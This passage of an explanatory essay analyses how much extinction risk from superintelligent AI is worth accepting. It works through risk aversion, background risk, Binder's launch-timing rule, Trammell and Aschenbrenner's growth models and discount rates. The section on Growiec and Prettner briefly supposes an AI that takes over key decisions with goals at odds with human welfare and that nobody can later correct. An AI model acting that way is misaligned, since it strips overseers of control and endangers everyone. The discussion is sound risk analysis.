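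Bostrom told another critic that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more complex view and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't make the paper a guide to policy, and Bostrom says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström's claim about public opinion is only a guess, and in the hospital study, researchers asked patients about trading time for health, not about gambling with everyone's lives. Researchers could ask people directly what risk they would accept for a much longer life.

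Such a survey would not settle who is entitled to decide. Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, even though it compares humanity to a patient facing surgery. When another critic raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final choice but can still benefit from someone working out the odds. He also thinks the actual decision will probably not come from an ideally fair process, so it is more useful to ask which way people should try to push it.

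## Choosing how averse to risk the calculation is

A launch swaps a fairly safe ordinary life for a gamble on a much better one, so the acceptable risk depends on how much better that life would be. Economists model this with a risk aversion parameter, γ, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption grows. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At γ = 2 the value falls to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth.

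### Why growth has a ceiling

Jones measures consumption as a multiple c of today's US average and treats death as zero. A year of life is then worth

**value of a year = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)**

At γ = 1, ln c replaces the second term. The constant ū has to be large enough to make life better than death. Jones sets it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, or about $250,000 for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

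When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so a year of life can never be worth more than ū. At γ = 2, ū is 7 and a year today is worth 6, so unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's is now. The maximum gain is a third at γ = 1.5 and a twelfth at γ = 3. At γ = 1, welfare has no ceiling, but it rises slowly as consumption grows.

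### How long to run a risky AI

In Jones's model of a risky AI, population and the discount rate scale the gain from another year of use and the loss from its danger equally, so they cancel. The AI should run until

**value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 years of consumption, and γ determines how fast it rises towards 10.

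At γ = 1, the value is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth and carries a total risk of 33%. For comparison, US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. That takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. At γ = 3, consumption needs to rise by 27%, which takes about 2.4 years and carries a 2% risk.

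Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, a difference that a single average figure hides. At γ = 2, an American who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and so would never want to switch it on.

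### A single gamble

In a second model, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone is worth accepting to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10%. He also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and an AI that halves the death rate. The row for γ = 1.5 comes from putting that value into his equations. His figures for γ = 1 use γ = 1.01.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths |
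|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides summarise the first column as "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, which fits only γ = 3.

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3, because much of the gain would come anyway. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth adds a sixth to the value of a year of life, but ordinary 2% growth would deliver half of that gain over time. At γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that many economists use values of γ above 1.

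Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to about 25% even at γ = 3, because the ceiling limits how good a year can be, not how many years people live. Jones assumes the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With his net discount rate of 1%, those lifespans are worth 50 and 67 years today. A launch with risk x is worthwhile if (1 − x) × 67 exceeds 50, so the highest acceptable risk is 25% before counting any growth. Faster growth adds only 1.5 points at γ = 3. With no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

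Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". For one person, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad, so only the total chance of dying matters. Risk aversion (γ) therefore has a large effect on estimates that count only income, and a much smaller one on estimates in which AI also cures disease.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculations but distinguish several ways in which AI could end badly. They consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Such an AI may never arrive, and if it does, it may not take over the important decisions. If it takes over, its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start. An AI whose goals are good at first can still cause a catastrophe later if nobody can correct it when circumstances change. If each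 step has a 50% chance, the total probability of catastrophe is 19%.

The table shows which dangers the planner would accept rather than do without such an AI, assuming a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a takeover. The last row also includes a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction.

| What the planner would accept | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of extinction at takeover | Anything short of certainty | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
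| Earliest date for certain extinction | 20 years | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Highest risk that AI goes wrong after 50 years | Any | Any | 1.2% | None |

One passage in the paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table and summary have 0.28%.

The paper also considers a danger that builds up as the economy grows. At γ = 1, the planner would accept a yearly extinction risk that starts at about 0.9% and keeps rising, but at γ = 1.5 or 2, the planner would accept essentially none.

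The February 2026 version of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec 2026) used a baseline of γ = 2 and reported a highest acceptable risk of one in 100,000. The revised version uses γ = 1.5 with the same growth forecast and discount rate, and its figure is more than 200 times as high.

### The value of life behind the thresholds

At γ = 2, the acceptable one-time risk is 4.9% in Jones and only 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner. Most of the gap comes from the different values the two models use for a year of life. Their different growth and discount rates explain little of it.

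Jones takes that value from American data. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, life would stop being worth living below about 85 cents a year. At γ = 1, this makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, fairly close to Jones's 6. At γ = 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, while US agencies value a whole life at $10–14 million. At γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption.

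With life valued so highly, a year today at γ = 1.5 is already worth 99.5% of the most that any year could be worth, so extra growth can justify almost no risk. In Jones's model the figure is 75%. The table uses Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life.

| γ | Their value of life | Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
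| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey is about 36 times the paper's threshold at γ = 1.5, but well below the 16% threshold that follows from the American data. If life stopped being worth living at $400 a year instead of the paper's 85 cents, the threshold would be about 6%. So the paper's conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion should almost never build such an AI depends on a value of life that no wage study or survey supports. With Jones's value of life, a higher γ still makes the planner more cautious, but the threshold falls much more slowly.

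### What people would give up

Growiec and Prettner report the share of yearly consumption that a planner would give up for a safe AI only for γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. The planner would give up 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. It would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% immediate risk, and 94% if there were also a 10% chance of a catastrophe 50 years later. Even if both risks were only 1%, it would give up 25%.

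These shares are less drastic than they look because the modeled economy grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption is back at today's level in about seven years. The early years would still be very hard, and the calculation understates that hardship because it treats life as worth living on less than a dollar a year.

Growiec and Prettner call the figures a lower limit on what people would pay for complete safety, because most estimates put γ above 1. The calculation leaves open whether any amount of money could buy that safety. Jones's optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP measures something different, because it depends on how much each dollar lowers the risk.

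### Risk aversion over years of life

Extra years can lose value in the same way as extra income, and the γ for years need not equal the γ for consumption. Suppose that a life of T more years is worth T^(1 − γ). Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison, 1,400 years against 40, then gives

**highest acceptable risk = 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1 − γ)**

To help readers judge each value of γ, the last column of the table shows how many certain years of life a person with that value would accept instead of a coin flip between 40 more years and immediate death.

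| γ for years | 1,400 years are worth | Highest acceptable risk | Certain equivalent of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times as much as 40 | 97% | 20 years |
| 0.26 | 14 times | 93% | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 6 times | 83% | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30% | 2 weeks |

A cautious person might accept ten certain years instead of the coin flip, but hardly anyone would accept two weeks. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require a γ of about 0.97, at which a person would trade the coin flip for about a tenth of a second of life. Plausible levels of risk aversion over years of life leave the threshold above 80%.

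Discounting the future can also make people more cautious. Someone who gives full weight to the next 100 years and none to later ones would accept a risk of up to 60%. Discounting at 3% lowers that threshold to 44%, as in Bostrom's equations, so a fairly ordinary discount rate has a larger effect here than any plausible γ.

At γ = 1 or above, this formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it is acceptable. Jones avoids the problem for consumption by adding ū. An analyst who takes a γ of 1.5 from studies of income and applies it to years of life will have to reject every launch, as well as everyday risks such as crossing the road.

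### Why a short delay depends less on γ

In the launch-or-never decision, γ determines how much better 1,400 years of life are than 40. With a two-year delay, launching now and launching later can both lead to the same long life, so its value cancels out of the comparison and only the chance of reaching it matters. The worked case's break-even formula therefore doesn't contain γ.

Risk aversion still has a small effect, because people who wait are nearly certain to live through most of the two years before the launch, and those years count for more the more averse to risk people are. The original break-even figure of about 1.4 percentage points counts only lives. Counting years of life as well lowers it to about 1.2 points at a γ of 0 or 0.26 and 0.9 points at 0.5. The chance of success needed to make a launch better than never launching changes far more, from 3% to 17% as γ rises from 0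 to 0.5. At γ = 0.9, two certain years are worth half as much as 1,400, so waiting would be better than launching immediately even if safety research achieved nothing, which is a further reason to doubt that anyone's γ is so high.

In models where AI only raises income, a high γ can make it best to delay AI forever. Suppose that γ is 3 and the highest acceptable risk is Jones's figure of 1.9%. If research could never get the risk below 3%, the planner should never stop delaying. This would rarely happen if the planner expected AI to extend lives, because the acceptable risk would be much higher.

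### Evidence on γ

Growiec and Prettner base their preferred value of 1.5 on studies of individual behaviour. Lashkari gets much lower values from research on how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which finds that people with 10% more income value their lives about 5–10% more. In Jones's model, each 1% rise in income raises the value of life by about γ + 0.17 percent, so these studies imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At γ = 2, a 10% higher income would raise the value of life by about 22%, more than twice the studies' upper figure of 10%.

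Taken literally, Lashkari's range leads to reckless advice. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with a γ below 0.9 who followed Jones's rule would never stop, even though extinction would then be certain in the long run. The shrinking chance of an ever-richer future would always outweigh the loss. Few people would accept that, but it doesn't prove the income studies wrong. They compare people whose incomes differ by modest amounts, and nobody has observed how the value of life changes when consumption rises 55-fold.

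Part of the conflict may arise because the standard formula uses one number, γ, to describe how much people dislike gambles, how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, and how fast the value of life rises with income. Someone can be cautious about gambles and still be happy for their income to grow quickly. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model can't separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, and they suggest using more flexible preferences in future work. Using γ also assumes that the odds are known, so a dislike of acting on unknown odds would have to be modeled separately.

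Even a perfect estimate of individuals' risk aversion might not apply to extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research by Robson and Samuelson, who argue that natural selection should make people more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once than to an equal danger that strikes people separately. A population can recover from many separate deaths, but not from losing everyone. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones accepts that many people would not, and that their view could justify lower thresholds. Both points suggest that estimates from wages and savings are too low for extinction, though nobody has measured by how much.

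Growiec and Prettner also give a reason to use a lower γ. A few leaders of AI companies may make the decision for everyone, and their past success in business suggests that they are less averse to risk than most people. Competition may also push them to gamble. Jones similarly wonders whether entrepreneurs are close to γ = 1, where a 33% risk looks acceptable. The leaders' attitude to risk may help predict what their companies will do, but it is not a reason for the other people who would share the risk to accept it.

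## Counting the dangers that AI might remove

The worked case has so far included only ordinary deaths during the years of waiting. But nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer pathogens already exist, and delaying AI doesn't reduce the danger they pose. The letter b stands for the yearly background risk from such causes. If a successful AI would end that danger, each year of delay adds another year of exposure to it.

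Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help governments avoid wars, counter new biological weapons and foresee the results of large decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, likewise suggests that safe AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. Neither estimates how much of the danger AI would remove.

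### When to stop waiting

In 2021, Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off. Humanity faces a constant background risk b until someone launches AI. A launch at time t carries a risk p(t), which falls as safety research advances, and a successful launch makes humanity safe for good. The chance of reaching safety is

**e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))**

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction b and raises the second by however much p falls. The two effects balance when

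**yearly fall in AI risk = b × (1 − p)**

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk outweighs the background risk faced in the meantime. If the background risk is b a year and safety research removes a share s of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to b ÷ (b + s). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, that is about 1%.

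The same rule works for one living person if their yearly chance of dying replaces b, because the product is then their chance of being alive after the launch. Bostrom's formula for the launch risk is this rule with a small correction for deaths that would still happen after a successful launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same comparison to a laboratory deciding whether to pause for another month.

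Binder's model also shows why a single government might launch AI too early. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, ten times humanity's. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, that government would launch once the risk reached about 9%, while humanity would do better to wait until it was about 1%. If researchers then published a technique that lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately instead of waiting. Publishing safety research could therefore raise the total risk in some situations.

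### The worked case with a background risk

With b at 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds a 0.2% chance that everyone dies before the launch. For the 7.88 billion people who would otherwise still be alive, that is an expected loss of about 16 million lives, compared with 120 million ordinary deaths. The break-even formula for present people becomes

**break-even risk reduction ≈ (1 − p) × years of delay × (yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent + b × share of background risk AI would remove)**

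An analyst can add the two rates because death statistics do not yet include a global catastrophe. Background risk raises the break-even figure by 0.18 percentage points (0.90 × 2 × 0.1%), from about 1.37 to 1.55. The delay still has a net benefit, but it falls from about 50 million lives to 35 million. The delay's costs would exceed its benefits if b were above about 0.34% a year.

On a total view with no discounting, ordinary deaths barely affect the calculation because they do not stop humanity from continuing. The comparison depends almost entirely on humanity's chance of survival, which is 90% without the delay and 0.998 × 92%, or 91.8%, with it. Background risk is then nearly the only reason not to wait, and the delay breaks even if it reduces AI risk by only 0.18 points. The 2-point reduction is eleven times as large, so the delay would be worthwhile unless b, the background risk,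 were above about 1.1% a year.

The best delay changes even more. In the worked case, AI risk falls by about 10.6% a year. A planner who counts only present people should wait about five years if there is no background risk and a little under four if b is 0.1%. On the undiscounted total view, Binder's rule gives about 22 years, by which time the AI risk has fallen below 1%. That wait shrinks to about 16 years if b is 0.2% and under two years if b is 1%. These long waits assume that safety research keeps removing the same share of the risk for decades.

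Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. Under Binder's rule, that conclusion depends heavily on background risk being low.

### How large the background risk is

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute very little to b. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that they threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. At that rate, natural risk adds about 0.0002 points to the break-even figure. Almost all of b therefore comes from human activity, for which there is no comparable record.

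Toby Ord's 2020 estimates are a common starting point. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of extinction, still uses his figure of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century and says that surveys of experts have produced similar figures. Ord's 1 in 6 includes a 10% chance from AI, so an analyst who used it as the background risk would count AI twice. If the other dangers are independent of AI, they account for a risk of about 7.4% a century, or about 0.08% a year.

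Shulman and Thornley's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which they take from Ord, also imply an annual risk of about 0.08%. But these figures include events that could leave up to 3 billion people alive. Such an event is more than half as bad as extinction for present people, though on the total view it could be much less bad than extinction if the survivors rebuilt.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's danger at about 0.1% a year to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Their number covers every danger from human technology, so it too may include AI.

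| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly risk | Break-even for a two-year delay, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers | Extinction | Under 0.00012% | 0.0002 points |
| Ord, without AI | Extinction | 0.08% | 0.14 points |
| Shulman and Thornley, without AI | At least 5 billion deaths | 0.08% | 0.15 points |
| Stern's figure | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Forum participant who proposed 0.1 points a year | War, pandemic or other shock that leaves AI in worse hands | 1% | 1.8 points |

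The close agreement among the three middle estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because two come from the same philosopher and Stern's is a round number that other economists have reused. The 1% guess describes a much broader event. A war that puts AI in worse hands might raise the risk of a bad launch without ending humanity. An analyst should count such a war as a rise in p, weighted by the chance of the war.

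### Whether faster progress is safer

In Binder's model, a constant background risk eventually destroys humanity, so any launch with some chance of success is better than never launching. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let the risk change as technology advances.

They start with state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. The total danger is then

**total hazard = sum over all technology levels of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there)**

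Moving through a dangerous level of technology twice as fast halves the danger from it. If the yearly hazard eventually falls fast enough, its sum over all future years is finite, humanity may survive, and faster progress improves its chances. If the hazard never falls far enough, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice, because humanity would stay at a dangerous level forever. The technology of 1924 was probably safer, but returning to it would mean living through the past century's nuclear stand-offs again, and repeating them often enough would presumably end in disaster.

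The hazard might fall because richer societies spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less and life is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described pollution the same way.

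This happens fast enough only if risk aversion (γ) is above 1. At γ = 1, the yearly danger shrinks in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow for its sum over all years to stay finite, and below 1 it settles at a constant level. The planner in Jones's model who accepts a 33% risk at γ = 1 would therefore never make the world safe enough to last indefinitely.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year, and the danger rises for about another 25 years before it falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI caused the jump, an extra AI risk of about 1.1% would cancel the benefit. That is less than the 2 percentage points of risk that two years of safety research remove in the worked case.

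The illustration also weakens Binder's argument that any launch is better than none. If the 35% chance of disaster came entirely from dangers other than AI, and a successful AI removed them all, launching would be better than never launching only if the AI's own risk were below 35%.

### What reverses the result

The case for speed is much weaker for step risk, which in the simplest models is the same at any speed. In those models, stopping altogether lowers the risk because nobody develops the remaining technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ, to describe how the yearly danger responds to the speed of progress. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total risk does not change. Faster progress raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

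If a planner responds well to danger, acceleration can lower risk even at a higher ζ. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), where β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces danger. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that threshold is 5. But the model favors speed because it assumes that one safety effort can cover many simultaneous experiments. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that the effect of speed on step risk remains ambiguous.

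Uneven progress can also reverse the result. In one of their examples, protective policies improve with time, however fast technology advances. Humanity may survive if the danger from technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if technology speeds up so much that the danger grows faster than that. AI developers could create a similar mismatch if AI sped up research on dangerous capabilities but safety work still took years of human judgement, testing and negotiation. The worked case assumes something close to this, because its AI risk falls with time spent on research. Much of the apparent conflict between Binder's advice to wait and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed comes from their different assumptions about what makes AI safer.

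Even the version with a planner works only if danger would fall when a society froze its consumption and spent all further output on safety. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption shrinks to nothing. According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version linked danger to consumption, while the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 model links danger to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. But it still assumes that spending can control that danger, and the best evidence for this comes from ordinary hazards such as pollution.

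Governments may also fail to spend more on safety as their countries become richer. In that case, faster growth might bring the dangers sooner without the protection that extra spending would provide. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy on catastrophic risk is far from optimal even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

In conference slides of the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list what someone must believe to prefer faster AI purely on safety grounds: that AI will speed up all technology, that danger depends on the level of technology or rises at most slightly more than proportionally with the speed of progress, and that policymakers will balance consumption and safety well. They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI use or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

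A newer version of the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, took this as proof that pausing merely increases exposure to danger. But the blog also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth raises step risk when danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. A positive rate also rules out only permanent stagnation, and the safest rate could still be lower than the 30% a year that some models predict from AI.

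### Whether AI would remove the dangers

All these calculations change sign if AI adds to the other dangers. The Giblin lecture treats the chance of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. AI can raise both. The lecture argues that companies have stronger reasons to build dangerous capability, which brings them profit, than to build defences, whose benefits go largely to rivals and future generations.

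This matters most in biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the possibility that scientists have already made the discoveries needed for a new biological catastrophe, and that general technological progress, most likely in AI, will make them usable. It also predicts that scientists will turn quickly to solutions once a danger becomes obvious. It gives about even odds that faster science can reduce existential risk, so the direction of the effect is unsettled.

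Bostrom thinks AI is more likely to make the world deadlier than safer in the period just before superintelligence. He mentions swarms of autonomous drones, political disorder, and a contest for AI that leads to a major war. The shorter pause he recommends in a deadlier world makes sense only if a successful launch also ends the rivalry. If two countries would keep competing after one launched, the risk of war would exist with or without a launch, and the formula should leave it out.

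In Growiec and Prettner's model, danger builds up with growth, the opposite of Binder's safe future. A planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little of this danger, even if it is capped. The table shows the worked case under several assumptions about the background risk b and AI's effect on it. Where AI doubles b, the doubling starts at launch and is permanent.

| Background risk before AI | Effect of AI | Break-even, present people | Break-even, undiscounted total view |
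|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.37 points | Close to 0 |
| 0.1% a year | Removes all of it | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% a year | Removes half | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% a year | Doubles it | 1.19 | −0.18 |
| 1% a year | Removes all of it | 3.23 | 1.83 |

A negative figure means that the delay would be worthwhile even if safety research achieved nothing, because it postpones a more dangerous world. For present people, the choice among the middle three rows hardly matters, because most of the harm from delay comes from ordinary deaths. On the total view, whether delay does net harm depends on whether AI removes or adds to the background risk.

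### Protection without superintelligence

The case for hurrying AI also weakens if something short of superintelligence can remove the same dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument that an early superintelligence would spare humanity the risks of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. It argues in response that people can change the order in which technologies arrive without hurrying AI, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy Bostrom called differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing research as a whole.

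Limited AI systems could reduce dangers other than AI by spotting outbreaks or designing vaccines. If they halved a background risk of 0.1% whether or not anyone launched a superintelligence, the best wait before launch would lengthen from about 22 years to 28 on the undiscounted total view. Ordinary spending could also reduce these dangers. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points over ten years, while the dangers other than AI add up to about 0.8 points in that time.

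The weakness in this argument is that protective and dangerous uses can be hard to separate. A model that can design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, so releasing it early could raise the background risk it was supposed to lower. Tools that mainly detect or block attacks, such as wastewater monitoring, are a safer basis for assuming a lower b.

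## Deciding whether future generations count, and at what discount rate

The worked case compares 120 million deaths during a delay with 8 billion deaths in a catastrophe. Extinction would also prevent every later birth. An analyst has to decide how many of those future lives to count, and whether to give them less weight because they come later.

### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that our local supercluster holds about 10^13 stars and that an average star could support ten billion people. Each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, and far more if computers could run simulated people. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than speeding up progress, because galaxies last for billions of years while policies can delay settlement by years or decades at most. He calculated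 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The arithmetic is simple if the future lasts a billion years at a steady level of welfare. One percentage point of survival is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. The number of stars cancels out, because delay and extinction both lose lives at the same yearly rate, so only the length of the future matters. The break-even formula becomes

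**break-even risk reduction ≈ (1 − p) × years of delay ÷ years the future lasts**

For the two-year delay, the break-even risk reduction is 0.90 × 2 ÷ 1 billion, or about two in a billion, compared with 1.4 percentage points when only present people count. The 2-point reduction in the worked case would justify a wait of about 22 million years. Such a long wait would be absurd given background risk, which at 0.1% a year is enough by itself to raise the two-year break-even figure to the 0.18 points found earlier.

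Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots", because voters would reject the sacrifices it would require. They suggest that policy should reflect concern for future people to the extent that voters are willing to pay for it, for example by funding refuges that would help civilisation recover from a disaster. They expect policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to lower existential risk almost as much as policy based on the value of future people.

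### Population views as a weight

One number can represent the main views about future people. Let w be the weight on a life that exists only if humanity survives, compared with a present life. Then

**break-even risk reduction ≈ (1 − p) × deaths during the delay ÷ (present lives + w × future lives)**

On the person-affecting view, w is 0, and on the total view it is 1. On a critical-level view, the value of a new life is its welfare minus a set level. If that level is half the welfare of a typical future person, w is 0.5. If it is higher than that person's welfare, w is negative and future people's existence counts against survival.

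The table gives the break-even figure for the two-year delay. The smaller future is roughly what current birth rates imply, and the larger one is ten billion people alive at any time for a million years.

| View | w | 25 billion future lives | 100 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 0 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Critical level at 90% of typical welfare | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
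| Critical level at 50% of typical welfare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |

If the future is large, the decision depends almost entirely on whether w, the weight given to future people, is zero. Giving them a tenth of full weight leads to almost the same decision as giving them full weight. If the future is small, the result changes gradually with w, and the 2-point reduction is enough at every weight. Adding a single future generation of 8 billion people, as Jones did in a variant of his spending model, lowers the figure from 1.4 to about 0.7 points.

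Person-affecting views also count people who will exist whatever anyone chooses, but this adds almost nobody, so w stays at 0 in practice. Bostrom points out that any policy with large effects changes which sperm meets which egg, so different policies lead to different future people.

A person-affecting planner still has reason to care about speed. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody alive today could live to enjoy a much better future, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a loss on the scale of poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of dramatic life extension below about 1%, and the possible gain could be enormous. A person-affecting planner therefore has to weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper.

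### What a discount rate does to delay

Suppose a planner on the total view discounts future welfare by 2% a year. A steady future, however long, is then worth only about 50 years of welfare today, and one percentage point of risk is worth 1% of that, or half a year, instead of 10 million years. A two-year delay gives up two years of a better future that has a 90% chance of arriving, an expected loss of 1.8 years. The delay must therefore reduce risk by about 3.6 points (1.8 / 0.5) to break even, so the 2-point reduction is no longer enough.

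In general, for a future far better than the present,

**break-even risk reduction ≈ (1 − p) × ((1 + discount rate)^(years of delay) − 1)**

The size of the future does not appear in this formula, because a delay postpones everything after the launch by two years. The last column of the table counts only present people, so it also includes their deaths during the delay.

| Yearly discount rate | One point of risk is worth | Break-even, total view | Break-even, present people |
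|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million years | Two in a billion | 1.4 points |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 0.2 points | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 1 year | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 6 months | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 3.5% | 3.5 months | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 7% | 1.8 months | 13.0 | 14.6 |

In the worked case, the delay is worthwhile only at discount rates below about 1.1% on the total view, or below about 0.34% if only present people count. The limits for background risk are the same, because discounting and background risk shrink later benefits in the same way. At discount rates of 2% or more, the delay isn't worthwhile on either view, so it makes little difference whether future people count.

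Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by 10 million years. He wrote that some discounting would not change his conclusion that reducing this risk should take priority over faster development, but that is true only at very low discount rates. Even at 0.1% a year, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of only about ten years.

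The table assumes that life after a successful launch is so much better that the two years before it hardly count. If welfare per year rose tenfold, the break-even figure at 2% on the total view would be about 3.2 points, and if it only doubled, about 1.6. If life were no better after the launch, the figure would be slightly negative. The delay would then be worthwhile even if safety research achieved nothing, because it would postpone a risk that brings no benefit. Bostrom's 2026 results on discounting follow the same pattern.

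Discounting raises the cost of delay and lowers the value of safety spending, and both favour launching sooner with less preparation. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the value of the lives saved would rise from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion if the discount rate were 2% a year instead of 7%.

### Impatience and growth

Economists discount for two quite different reasons. Pure time preference counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. Discounting for growth reflects the fact that later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. The standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, adds the two:

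**discount rate for money = pure time preference + γ × growth rate**

Only pure time preference applies directly to welfare. Many philosophers reject it because suffering is no milder if it happens in 2150. The growth term applies to dollars and does not make a richer person's life worth less. The studies Lashkari cites suggest the value of a life rises almost in proportion to income, which roughly cancels the growth term when γ is 1.

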